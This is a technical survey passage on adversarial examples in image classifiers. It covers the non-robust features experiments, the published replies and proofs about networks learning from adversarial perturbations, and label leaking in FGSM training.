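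$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y \, f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second even for $\gamma = 0$, so an attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average.

The sum $s$ in the earlier worked example is a feature of this kind. It multiplies each pixel by the sign of its class signal and adds the results. After scaling, its usefulness is 0.91, where 1 is the maximum, and an attack with a budget of 8/255 lowers this to −1.95. Ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label, including this one.

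The definition covers more than Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out the robust usefulness of a linear feature $a \cdot x$ under an L2 budget:

$$\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] - \varepsilon \, \frac{\|a\|_2}{\text{sd}(a \cdot x)}$$

The second term is large when the weights are large compared with how much $a \cdot x$ varies over real images. Goh could therefore make a non-robust feature by mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. The mixture still predicts the label, but only because of its robust part. This construction is much like boundary tilting. Similarly, Nakkiran called the definition "vacuous" because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the natural data.

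### The experiment

The definition may be too loose, but the experiment is more discriminating:

1. Train a ResNet-50 on clean images in the ordinary way.
2. Pick a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that always takes the next class in the dataset's list.
3. Run 100 steps of targeted PGD to make the ResNet-50 assign the image to the target class.
4. Replace the true label with the target class.
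5. Train a new network on these images, and test it on clean images with their true labels.

The budget for CIFAR-10 is an L2 length of 0.5, which changes each pixel by about 2.3 of its 255 steps if spread evenly. The other dataset, restricted ImageNet, has a budget of 3 and groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird and insect.

| Training set | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
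| --- | --- | --- |
| Original images, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards random targets, target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class, target labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule gives lower scores but stronger evidence. With random targets, the visible content of an image is unrelated to its label, so the new network gains nothing by learning that content. With the fixed rule, the visible content predicts the label perfectly. Every ship is labelled "truck", and every image labelled "ship" shows a horse. The network could fit the whole training set from the visible content alone. In a clean photograph of a ship, the visible content therefore suggests "truck", while the non-robust features suggest "ship".

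On clean CIFAR-10 images, the student network gave the true class 43.7% of the time and the next class 16.2% of the time. When Ilyas and colleagues instead computed the perturbations against an adversarially trained network, the student gave the true class 5.8% of the time and the next class 65.5% of the time. Such small perturbations usually can't change a robust network's answer, so they contained little that was associated with the new label, and the student learned to give each class the next class's label.

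The original result also held on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, where the networks scored 44% with the fixed rule and 55% with random targets.

The result also counts against Goh's mixed features as the main cause. If the attacked network relied on them, the attack would change only the fragile, useless part. A student could learn that part from the training images, but it would not help on clean images. There, the student would have to fall back on the wrong labels it had learned. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) made this argument in *Discussion and Author Responses*, in reply to Goh, who had also noticed that the experiment separates the two kinds of feature even though the definition does not.

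Ilyas and colleagues got even higher accuracy without a fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. They altered a training image until it produced roughly the same activations in a standard network's last hidden layer as a second image did, then gave it the second image's label. The altered image still looked mostly like the original, but a network trained on such images reached 87.68% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10.

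### Does visible content leak into the perturbations?

Random targets remove the link between visible content and label, but the attack can restore a little of it. In a simple example from Engstrom and colleagues, one robust feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature's average agreement with the label is zero before the attack and 0.1 afterwards. A student can learn from this weak but consistent signal and apply what it learned to clean images, where the feature is at full strength. With flipped labels, the agreement only rises from −1 to −0.9, so the feature still points to the wrong class.

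To measure this leakage, Goh (*Robust Feature Leakage*, 2019) took the ten linear features of a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10, one per class. Because the features are linear, their robustness can be checked exactly. Goh then trained a linear model on the perturbed data using only these features. The model scored 23.5% on clean test images with random targets and 6.81% with the fixed rule, compared with 10% for random guessing.

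Goh compared the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which matches the result for restricted ImageNet, not the 63.3% for CIFAR-10. The leakage could therefore account for a larger share of the CIFAR-10 result than Goh suggested. The 23.5% is also only a lower bound, since a deep network could use robust features that a linear model can't. With random targets, Ilyas and colleagues' perturbations from an adversarially trained network gave a similar 25.2%, measured after accuracy had declined during training.

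Goh found no leakage with the fixed rule and concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the fixed-rule dataset partly to address the concern about leakage. The random-target result alone is therefore weak evidence for non-robust features, although researchers cite it most often.

### Learning from another network's mistakes

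*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) reported a similar result without perturbations. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two epochs, reaching 63.1% test accuracy, and used it to label the training images. Wallace then trained a new ResNet-18 on only the 18,768 images that the first one mislabelled, keeping its wrong labels. The new network scored 49.7% on clean test images.

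The images don't even have to come from the same task. Wallace trained a small network to read MNIST digits and had it label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might become an "8". A second network, which saw only the clothing and these labels, then classified 91.04% of real digits correctly. Adjusting the clothing pictures to match the brightness statistics of MNIST raised this to 94.5%. (The effect was much weaker in Fowl and colleagues' test with house numbers.)

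Wallace concluded that Ilyas and colleagues' result is a special case of distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs. The labels look wrong to a person, but they match the first network's outputs, so they carry information about it. Wallace also gave random labels to 32 random points on a plane and trained a small network to fit them all. A second network, trained only on adversarial examples for the first, got 23 of the 32 original points right, compared with an average of 16 for guessing. The effect is modest, but because the original labels were random, it suggests that a network can recover some of another's decision boundary even when that boundary is arbitrary.

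Engstrom and colleagues replied that this explanation mostly restates their own hypothesis. They argued that the student can have a different architecture from the attacked network, so it must be learning features rather than copying weights. If it learned only useless features, it would do badly on clean images. They interpreted the network's mistakes in Wallace's experiment the same way. A half-trained network might call a horse on grass a "frog" because it associates green with frogs, and the student then learns an association that often holds.

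Wallace is right that networks can learn from wrong labels without perturbations. In Wallace's experiment, the labels came from the first network, so the information lies in which image got which label. But in the fixed-rule experiment, the labels depend only on the true classes, so anything the student learns about the real task has to come from the perturbations.

Distillation also leaves open why some perturbations that fool the first network would teach the student better than others. If matching that network's answers were enough, they should all work equally well.

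### Perturbations that fool only one network

Nakkiran tested this by constructing perturbations that fool one network and no others. An ordinary targeted attack is likely to add real features of the target class. To turn a dog into an aeroplane, for instance, the gradient may make the picture slightly bluer, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. To prevent this, Nakkiran trained ten more ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights, and made the attack lower a combined loss:

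$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

The first term pushes the attacked network $f$ towards the target class $t$. The second keeps the ten other networks $f_i$ on the true class $y$, so any pattern that also pushes them towards $t$ raises the loss.

These perturbations almost always fooled the attacked network but hardly ever fooled a newly trained one, even one not used in the attack. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with both kinds of perturbation. In the table, "transfer" is how often the attack makes a newly trained network choose the target class. The last two columns describe a student trained on the attacked images with their target labels.

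| Perturbation | Fools the attacked network | Transfer | Student gives true class | Student gives next class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

All four training sets match the attacked network's answers about equally well, so distillation in the broad sense cannot explain why students learned the real task from PGD perturbations but not from Nakkiran's. Engstrom and colleagues made the same point against Wallace. They added that a deep network can fit so many functions that its answers on a training set need not determine its behaviour on other inputs.

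One weakness of Nakkiran's design is that the second term may do more than remove patterns of the target class. It rewards any change that makes the other networks more confident in the true class, so the attack may strengthen the ship-like patterns in a ship before the student is trained to label it a truck. The student would then do badly on clean images partly because the perturbations had trained it to match patterns with the wrong labels.

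*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* includes a version that avoids this problem. It repeats both of Ilyas and colleagues' experiments and gets clean accuracies of 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with the fixed rule. With perturbations made by Nakkiran's method, these fall to 11.3% and 7.8%. The random-target result is more informative because the label is unrelated to the true class, so strengthening the true class's patterns can't teach the student to link them to a particular wrong label. The student's near-chance accuracy therefore suggests that the perturbations contained almost nothing it could use.

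Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile even when the data contain no fragile patterns. The images were entirely black (−1) or entirely white (+1), with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. But when a ResNet-18 was trained until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 such images, a change of 0.01 was enough to alter its answer on almost every test image. Stopping training after one epoch gave a robust network, so the fragility came from fitting the wrong labels, as in Tanay and Griffin's similar experiment.

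Engstrom and colleagues accepted all this. They said they had meant to claim only that many adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing the "bugs" in networks would not be enough to make them robust. They also argued that if PGD leaked only a little useful information, students would mostly follow the visible content, whereas theirs followed the true class more often, by 43.7% to 16.2%. That result is not general, because Nakkiran's students followed the visible content more often after L-infinity PGD, and the true class only slightly more often after L2 PGD.

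### Transfer predicts learning

In Nakkiran's table, the more often a perturbation transfers to other networks, the more a student learns from it about the real task. Ilyas and colleagues had found the same relationship by varying the student instead of the perturbation. They trained five architectures on the fixed-rule dataset made with a ResNet-50 and measured how often adversarial examples for the ResNet-50 fooled ordinary networks of each architecture. The architectures fooled more often also learned more from the dataset. Five architectures are not many, but Engstrom and colleagues report that Nakkiran's non-transferable dataset falls on the same trend line.

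A perturbation therefore teaches the real task to the extent that it contains patterns that separately trained networks share. Noise that works only because of one network's particular weights teaches little or nothing, even if it reliably fools that network.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* turns this idea into a measurement. It measures how much an attack on an image changes the average output of four other copies of the network, trained from different starting weights. It then divides that change by the typical difference in output between clean images of the original and target classes. A score near 1 means that the attack changes the copies' average output about as much as a real change of class would. A score near 0 means that their average output barely changes, and the paper calls such a perturbation an adversarial bug.

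With a budget of 3/255, 39.6% of successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored below 0.1, compared with 0.2% at 8/255. The smallest perturbations that fool a network often exploit bugs, but attacks with a larger budget mostly use shared patterns. Changing those patterns required an average L2 length of 0.38, below the 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues allowed, which helps explain why networks learned so much from their perturbations.

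Bugs also rarely survive data augmentation. After random cropping, flipping, rotation and colour changes, ordinary PGD examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time, while non-transferable ones kept it 3.9% of the time and went back to their original class 85.7% of the time. Students usually train with such augmentation, so a bug might be hard to learn from even if it contained something useful.

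The two weaknesses respond to different kinds of training. Sharpness-aware minimisation searches for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. It cut the share of successful attacks scoring below 0.1 from 39.6% to 16.2% at a budget of 3/255. But it did not change the size of the perturbation needed to change shared patterns, while adversarial training made that perturbation about four times as large.

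Variety seems to matter as well as transfer, as Park and colleagues' weak results with universal perturbations suggest.

### Why networks share these patterns

Ilyas and colleagues argue that the patterns are in the data, so any network trained on the same kind of images is likely to find them. Gorton and Lewis give a more detailed account of what a perturbation contains, based on superposition, the overlapping of features in a crowded network. They propose that an attack acts on many useful features that overlap with the target, and that a student trained on attacked images learns those features. They did not train a student to test this, but they counted the features that attacks activate. In the last stage of a ResNet-18, clean images activated 126 features on average, PGD examples activated 351, and FGSM examples activated only 128.

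Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied transfer in small artificial networks where they could control the overlap between features. Correlations in the input data influenced how each network arranged its features, and as the arrangements became more alike across networks, the transfer rate rose from 5% to 98%. This fits the relationship between transfer and learning, but it qualifies the claim that the patterns are simply "in the data". The data influence which features overlap, but features overlap because the network lacks the space to keep them separate.

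### Beyond everyday photographs

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random-target experiment on five medical datasets, with a budget of 4/255. The students scored above chance on all five. On tissue slides they reached 59.24%, where guessing would give 11%, and on chest X-rays for pneumonia they reached 81.62%, where guessing would give 50%. (These figures average the accuracy over classes, because some classes are much more common than others.)

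Mouton and colleagues argue that above-chance accuracy must come from non-robust features alone. Goh's result shows that this claim is too strong, since random targets let some visible content leak into the perturbations. The pneumonia result may be an exception. The task has only two classes, so if every target differs from the true class, the targets are no longer random and the two labels are simply swapped, as in the harder version of the test.

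They also tested the students on images altered by blur, noise, compression and other common damage. Accuracy fell to just above chance on every dataset except the chest X-rays. A student can therefore apply what it learned from perturbations to new clean images from the same source but still fail when image quality changes. Ordinary networks had a similar weakness. On retinal scans, adversarial training lowered accuracy on undamaged images from 82.90% to 72.60% but raised it on damaged ones from 27.72% to 60.90%.

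*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects more broadly that Ilyas and colleagues' evidence for the usefulness of non-robust features comes only from supervised image classification, where a network learns from labelled pictures. The medical experiments extend the result to new kinds of image, but they also use supervised classification, so they do not answer this objection.

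## What has been proved about learning from perturbations?

Ilyas and colleagues inferred from experiments that perturbations contain patterns that predict the class. There are now proofs for networks with one hidden layer. The main ones are in two 2024 papers by Soichiro Kumano, Hiroshi Kera and Toshihiko Yamasaki. The first paper builds on an earlier theorem about the boundary that such a network learns.

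### A network with a linear boundary

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*, studied a two-class network with $m$ hidden units:

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j \, \phi(w_j \cdot x), \qquad \phi(z) = \max(z, \gamma z)$$

The activation $\phi$ is a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a constant $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 instead of setting them to zero. The output weights $a_j$ are fixed at $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$, so training changes only the hidden weights $w_j$. Training uses infinitely small gradient steps and continues forever.

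The theorem applies when the training inputs are nearly orthogonal, meaning that the dot product of any two is tiny compared with their squared lengths. For $N$ inputs of equal length $R$, no dot product may exceed $\gamma^3 R^2 / 3N$ in size. All the hidden units with positive output weights then converge to the same direction, and all those with negative output weights converge to another. The network's output is still non-linear, but its decision boundary is linear. For a new input $z$, the predicted class is the sign of

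$$B(z) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \lambda_n \, y_n \, (x_n \cdot z)$$

The network in effect measures how similar $z$ is to each training input $x_n$, and adds or subtracts that similarity according to the label $y_n$. The weights $\lambda_n$ are all positive and lie within a fixed range, so every training input contributes.

Near-orthogonality is a severe restriction. Frei and colleagues show that for normally distributed data, the number of input values $d$ should be of order $N^2$, where $N$ is the number of training examples. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which allows a few dozen training images, but the dataset has 50,000. They therefore describe CIFAR-10 as "not high-dimensional".

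### Two terms in the student's boundary

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, attack this boundary. Its gradient is the same at every input:

$$q = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \lambda_n \, y_n \, x_n$$

An attack with an L2 budget of $\varepsilon$ therefore adds $\varepsilon \, t_n \, q / \|q\|$ to image $x_n$, where $t_n$ is the target label, $+1$ or $-1$. The perturbation is a weighted sum of the training images, with one class added and the other subtracted. It may look like random noise because so many images overlap in it, but near-orthogonal images cannot cancel each other out. The perturbation in the earlier Gaussian example contained the signs of the class signal rather than the training images.

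A student now trains on the perturbed images with their target labels. If these images are still nearly orthogonal, Frei and colleagues' theorem applies again, with new weights $\lambda'_n$. In the perturbation's contribution, the target label appears twice, once in the perturbation and once as the training label. Since $t_n^2 = 1$, it drops out, and all the perturbations push the student in the same direction. After division by $\sum \lambda'_n$, the student's boundary is

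$$B'(z) = \underbrace{\frac{\sum_n \lambda'_n \, t_n \, (x_n \cdot z)}{\sum_n \lambda'_n}}_{\text{picture term}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon \, \frac{B(z)}{\|q\|}}_{\text{perturbation term}}$$

The picture term comes from the visible images and their wrong labels. The perturbation term is the teacher's boundary multiplied by a positive constant, so the student gives the same answer as the teacher if this term is larger than the picture term.

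With random targets, the picture term is a sum with random signs, and most of it cancels. For a test image that is slightly similar to many training images, the perturbation term is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{N}$. The picture term can still be larger if the test image closely resembles a few training images and has little in common with the rest, and the student may then repeat the wrong labels of those few images. Kumano and colleagues prove that for all other inputs, the student agrees with the teacher with probability at least 99.99% as $N$ and $d$ grow without limit. They also assume that the similarities in the teacher's own sum do not largely cancel, which roughly means the teacher has clear evidence about the test image.

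Flipped labels are harder, because the picture term then opposes the teacher directly. Suppose the images are exactly orthogonal, have length $R$ and all receive equal weight. Let $M$ be the average of $y_n x_n$, which has length $R/\sqrt{N}$. The student's boundary becomes

$$B'(z) = \left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\|M\|} - 1\right)(M \cdot z)$$

The student agrees with the teacher everywhere if $\varepsilon$ is larger than $R/\sqrt{N}$ and contradicts it everywhere if $\varepsilon$ is smaller. The Gaussian example has the same kind of threshold. The theorem covers only budgets below the threshold, because all perturbations lie along one direction and a larger budget would make the perturbed images too similar to each other to count as orthogonal. In this simple case, the theorem therefore predicts that a student trained on flipped labels learns the wrong task.

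To explain why students succeed in practice, Kumano and colleagues also assume that each image is the sum of a robust and a non-robust part, and that the teacher uses only the non-robust part. They base this on earlier experiments, not a proof. The random-target theorem is therefore better supported than the explanation of the fixed-rule result, even though the fixed-rule experiment is the stronger evidence for non-robust features.

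### Perturbations on pure noise

Kumano and colleagues also proved a version in which the attack perturbs random noise instead of photographs. The noise has no visible content for the student to learn from, and this version doesn't need the assumption about the teacher's evidence. Given enough dimensions, and at least as many noise inputs as the teacher had training images, the student should agree with the teacher on nearly any input. It should also correctly classify all of the teacher's training images, which it has never seen.

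The first test used artificial data. The teacher learned 1,000 random inputs with 10,000 values each, and the student trained on 10,000 fresh noise inputs, each with a perturbation of L2 norm 0.78, about 1.4% of the length of the noise. The student correctly classified 99% of the teacher's training inputs. A student trained on the same noise without perturbations scored 50%, the level of chance. With only 100 perturbed inputs, accuracy was 65%. For 10,000 noise inputs, the proof would require each input to have more than 100 million values, so the effect also occurs well outside the proved conditions.

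The teacher's labels in this experiment were random, so there was no real task to learn. The perturbations passed on what the teacher had memorised, much as they did in Wallace's experiment with random points on a plane. In general, the theorems prove that the student agrees with the teacher, not that either is correct. This supports both Wallace's distillation account and Ilyas and colleagues' features account. The two are hard to distinguish in this setting because the teacher's boundary is a sum of training images.

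The experiments on real images used much deeper networks: a six-layer convolutional network for MNIST and for Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and a WideResNet for CIFAR-10. The attack was PGD under three different limits. L0 limits the number of altered pixels, to 10 on MNIST, 35 on Fashion-MNIST and 150 on CIFAR-10. These are the students' accuracies on clean test images, where guessing gives 10%:

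| Dataset and attack | Images, random targets | Images, next-class targets | Noise, random targets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, L2 | 92.9% | 38.4% | 27.9% |
| MNIST, L-infinity | 89.1% | 10.3% | 31.9% |
| MNIST, L0 | 28.4% | 0.71% | 33.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, L2 | 54.8% | 25.1% | 30.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, L-infinity | 61.4% | 22.9% | 26.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, L0 | 10.5% | 1.31% | 26.2% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 77.1% | 42.8% | 10.2% |
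| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 77.2% | 51.5% | 9.74% |
| CIFAR-10, L0 | 54.9% | 16.8% | 9.87% |

For L2 perturbations on CIFAR-10 images, accuracy is close to what Ilyas and colleagues found with next-class targets and higher than what they found with random targets. More surprisingly, a student reached 54.9% accuracy on the real task after training on images with just 150 scattered pixels altered in each. On Fashion-MNIST, students learned from sparse perturbations when these were added to noise but not when they were added to images. Kumano and colleagues suggest that a few pixels cannot override a garment that fills most of the picture.

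The CIFAR-10 students learned nothing from noise. Kumano and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the gap between noise and natural images, and to the network's inability to extract features from noise that also work on photographs. The perturbations may also have been too faint. The noise values lie between −1 and 1, so a noise image has an L2 length of about 32 for CIFAR-10 and 16 for MNIST. The L2 budgets were 0.5 and 2 respectively, or 1.6% and 12% of those lengths. But faintness can't be the whole explanation, because the L-infinity budget for CIFAR-10 was 0.1, which allows a perturbation about 17% as long as the noise, and the student still scored 9.74%.

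A more likely reason is that the WideResNet is far from linear. In the theory, the gradient is the same everywhere, so an attack on noise adds exactly the same pattern as an attack on a photograph. In a deep network, the gradient depends on the input, and the gradient at a patch of static may have little in common with the gradients at photographs. Zhang and colleagues found that per-image perturbations seem to work only in combination with their own image, which fits this explanation. MNIST is easier than CIFAR-10 for a linear classifier, so the theory may describe it better.

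However, the CIFAR-10 and MNIST students also differed in their training, because only the CIFAR-10 students trained with random cropping and flipping. Kumano and colleagues do not report testing the CIFAR-10 students on fresh noise with fresh perturbations, which would show whether the students had learned a consistent pattern that is useless on photographs or had found no consistent pattern at all.

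### What wide networks allow

The first paper's perturbation budget may grow only in proportion to $\sqrt{d/N}$. For CIFAR-10, $\sqrt{d/N}$ is about 0.25, and the constants in the proof make the budget much smaller. In practice, L2 budgets usually scale with $\sqrt{d}$ and do not shrink as the dataset grows. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) removes this limit and several others by assuming a very wide hidden layer.

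| | First paper | Wide-network paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Nearly orthogonal | Any |
| Budget | At most of order √(d/N) | Any |
| Attack | On the boundary formula | One gradient step on the network |
| Training time | Infinite | Any |
| Activation | Leaky ReLU, no bias terms | ReLU or leaky ReLU, bias terms allowed |
| Width | Any | Grows at least with d² |
| Output layer | Frozen | Frozen |
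| Scope | Two classes, one hidden layer | Two classes, one hidden layer |

The extra width puts the network in a regime called lazy training. With so many hidden units, each unit's weights need to change only slightly for the network to fit its data. Nearly every unit therefore stays on the same side of its ReLU's kink as at random initialization. This makes the network almost linear in its weights, which makes the proof possible, but the network can still be nonlinear in its input.

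The perturbation of image $x_n$ now points along

$$\frac{T}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} y_k \, \Phi(x_n, x_k) \, x_k + \xi_n$$

where $T$ is the teacher's training time, for the simplest loss function. For a ReLU network, $\Phi(x_n, x_k)$ is the probability that a random hidden unit responds to both images, so training images similar to $x_n$ count for more. Different images therefore receive different perturbations, which is more realistic than a single shared pattern. The remainder $\xi_n$ comes largely from the network's random starting weights, and it matters less as training time and dimension increase. It resembles the "bugs" that fool only one network, since another network would start from different weights.

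*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (2022) proves that one gradient step on the input, of length about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, can fool two-layer networks trained in the lazy regime, where weights stay near their starting values. Bubeck and colleagues' theorem for untrained networks has the same scale.

For random targets, Kumano and colleagues prove that the student agrees with the teacher on an input $z$ with high probability when simplified formulas for their outputs have the same sign and are both far enough from zero. The result holds both for perturbations added to images and for perturbations alone. Adding them to images requires a larger training set because the wrongly labelled images themselves contribute noise.

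The matching-sign condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, and the theorem does not guarantee that it holds for any particular dataset. The condition holds if $z$ is consistently more similar to training images of one class than to those of the other. It is also easier to satisfy as the leaky ReLU's slope $\gamma$ approaches 1, where the activation is linear. So linearity still helps, even though the proof no longer needs a linear boundary.

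The theorems also require very wide networks. For CIFAR-10, $d^2$ is about 9.4 million hidden units, and the required width includes a further factor that can grow with training time. In experiments on artificial two-class data, about 100 hidden units were enough, so the requirement probably comes from the method of proof. A more fundamental limit, which Kumano and colleagues point out, is that in a network with one hidden layer, the "features" in a perturbation are just the raw training images. Deep networks also detect shapes and textures, and these theorems do not show how an attack adds those to an image.

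### Why the teacher relies on fragile features

Both papers take the teacher's boundary as given. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, ask why ordinary training leads a network to fragile features when robust ones are available. They model an image as a set of patches, a few of which contain a strong, robust feature of the class, such as a cat's ear, while many others contain a weak, non-robust one, such as a faint texture. They use a small convolutional network with a smoothed ReLU, which grows like the cube of its input near zero.

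Early in training, the network's weight on the robust feature, $A$, and its weight on the non-robust feature, $B$, grow roughly as follows:

$$A \leftarrow A + c \, A^2 \sum_{\text{robust}} \alpha^3, \qquad B \leftarrow B + c \, B^2 \sum_{\text{non-robust}} \beta^3$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the strengths of the two features in each patch, and $c$ depends on the learning rate. In Li and Li's simulation, each image has one robust patch of strength 2 and 15 non-robust patches of strength 1. The sums are $2^3 = 8$ and $15 \times 1^3 = 15$, so $B$ grows faster. The squared terms then widen this lead. If both weights start equal, $A$ has only about doubled by the time $B$ becomes large. By then the network classifies its training images correctly, the loss is close to zero, and little gradient is left to strengthen the robust feature.

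Li and Li prove that such a network has almost perfect clean accuracy and almost no robustness. The perturbation in their proof replaces the non-robust feature of one class with that of another. This perturbation depends on the data, not on the network's weights, which would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

In adversarial training, the network still learns the non-robust feature first, because the attack has little effect while the weights are small. Once $B$ is large, the attack can erase the weak feature. The simulation's attack budget of 1.2 leaves nothing usable of a patch of strength 1 but only reduces a patch of strength 2 to 0.8. Only the robust feature can then reduce the loss further, so $A$ catches up. In the simulation, clean accuracy was perfect while robust accuracy was still zero, and robust accuracy began to rise only after about 150 training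 steps.

The result depends on the relative strength and number of the two features. If the robust patch had a strength of 2.5, its sum would be 15.6, and the network would favour the robust feature. Li and Li argue that real images have the dense, weak structure, and they report that standard networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN learn mostly non-robust features. However, they measured this with images built from the features of another standard network, so some agreement is to be expected. The theorem partly supports Kumano and colleagues' assumption about flipped labels, but it concerns a different network and different data, so it does not complete their proof.

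### Perturbed images with true labels

These theorems about students all concern wrongly labelled images. Liu and colleagues (2026) studied unlearnable examples, which keep their true labels, by analysing one gradient step on a mixture of clean and perturbed images. They argue that the two kinds of image produce nearly orthogonal gradients, so learning from the perturbed images barely affects learning from the clean ones. In their experiments, a network trained on only the clean 40% of CIFAR-10 reached 88.56% accuracy, and adding the perturbed 60% made almost no difference.

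A single training step is weak evidence about a whole training run, and the result does not hold for every kind of noise. For example, adding images with autoregressive noise to a small clean set lowered accuracy.

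## How can a network do better on attacked images than on clean ones?

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3, an image network, on ImageNet with FGSM. It classified 76.6% of clean test images correctly, but 88.7% after FGSM had changed each pixel value by 8 out of 255. Accuracy should be lower on attacked images, because adversarial training keeps recomputing the noise to hurt the network being trained, whereas the noise in perturbation learning and most unlearnable datasets stays fixed.

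FGSM needs the true label to compute its gradient. As a control, they trained the same architecture with a one-step attack that never uses the true label and instead steps towards the class that the network rates least likely. Both networks trained on batches that were half clean and half attacked, with budgets drawn at random up to 16, and each was tested with its own training attack:

| Attack in training and testing | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
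| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM, uses the true label | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Least-likely class, ignores the true label | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

Kurakin and colleagues call the effect label leaking. They say an image's label has leaked if the network classifies the image correctly after an attack that uses the true label, but wrongly after a corresponding attack that doesn't. They argue that a one-step attack transforms the image in a simple, predictable way that a network can learn to recognise. The effect vanished when they used an iterative attack, presumably because its output is more varied. Mądry and colleagues similarly blame the very restricted set of examples that FGSM produces. They add that when the perturbation budget is small, the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD, so FGSM is then a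 reasonable attack to train on.

Leaking can also happen without raising the overall score. Kurakin and colleagues found that the adversarially trained MNIST network from 2014 leaked at most 79 labels out of 10,000 test images, at a budget of 0.3. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused far more errors than that.

Kurakin and colleagues recommend testing with attacks that use the network's predicted label instead of the true one. *PixelDefend* (2017) also does this during training, so that the network can't retrieve the true labels. But in Kurakin and colleagues' comparison, training on FGSM with predicted labels gave almost no protection. Under ordinary FGSM with a budget of 8, that network scored 40.9%, compared with 37.9% for a network with no adversarial training and 76.2% for one trained on the least-likely-class attack.

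Avoiding the true label doesn't produce real robustness either, since their network that failed under iterative attacks had trained on the least-likely-class attack.

### Why a linear model cannot leak

In Goodfellow and colleagues' formula for logistic regression, FGSM computed from the model's own gradient lowers every margin by $\varepsilon \|w\|_1$, where $w$ is the weight vector. The same holds for any linear model with two classes, whatever its weights. The attack can't correct a wrong answer, so accuracy on attacked images can't exceed accuracy on clean ones.

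No single image can meet the definition of a leaked label either. If the model still classifies the image correctly after the true-label attack, the original margin was larger than $\varepsilon \|w\|_1$. No other perturbation within the budget can lower the margin by more than that, so the model is also right under every other attack.

The linear student in the earlier worked example does not contradict this. It scored almost 100% on perturbed inputs and 1.3% on clean ones, but its perturbations came from a fixed teacher. When the student's own weights supply the gradient, reversing the weights also reverses the perturbation, so the student gains nothing.

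With more than two classes, the proof holds for the loss but not entirely for accuracy. The cross-entropy loss of a linear classifier is convex in the input, so FGSM raises it by at least $\varepsilon \|\nabla_x L\|_1$. FGSM could still correct an occasional wrong answer if the step lowers the score of the leading wrong class relative to that of the true class while raising the score of a third class.

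The linearity hypothesis therefore explains only part of label leaking. It explains why a small perturbation can carry a strong signal, but not how a network can do better on images altered to attack it than on clean ones, because that effect requires curvature.

### A slope that reverses

Let $s = \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x))$ be the direction of the FGSM step. The change in loss is the sum of the slopes along the way:

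$$L(x + \varepsilon s) - L(x) = \int_0^{\varepsilon} s \cdot \nabla_x L(x + t s) \, dt$$

At the start of the step, the slope of the loss is $\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1$, which is positive, so the loss can end lower than it began only if the slope turns negative during the step.

Here is an invented example with two classes. Suppose a positive score means class $+1$, and that along the attack direction the score is

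$$f(t) = f_0 + t - 3t^3$$

where $f_0$ is the score of the clean image and $t$ is measured in units of the budget. The score slopes upwards at the clean image. FGSM therefore moves an image with label $+1$ to $t = -1$, to lower its score, and an image with label $-1$ to $t = +1$, to raise it. But the curve has turned over by then. The scores are $f_0 + 2$ and $f_0 - 2$, so the attack pushes both images towards the correct answer.

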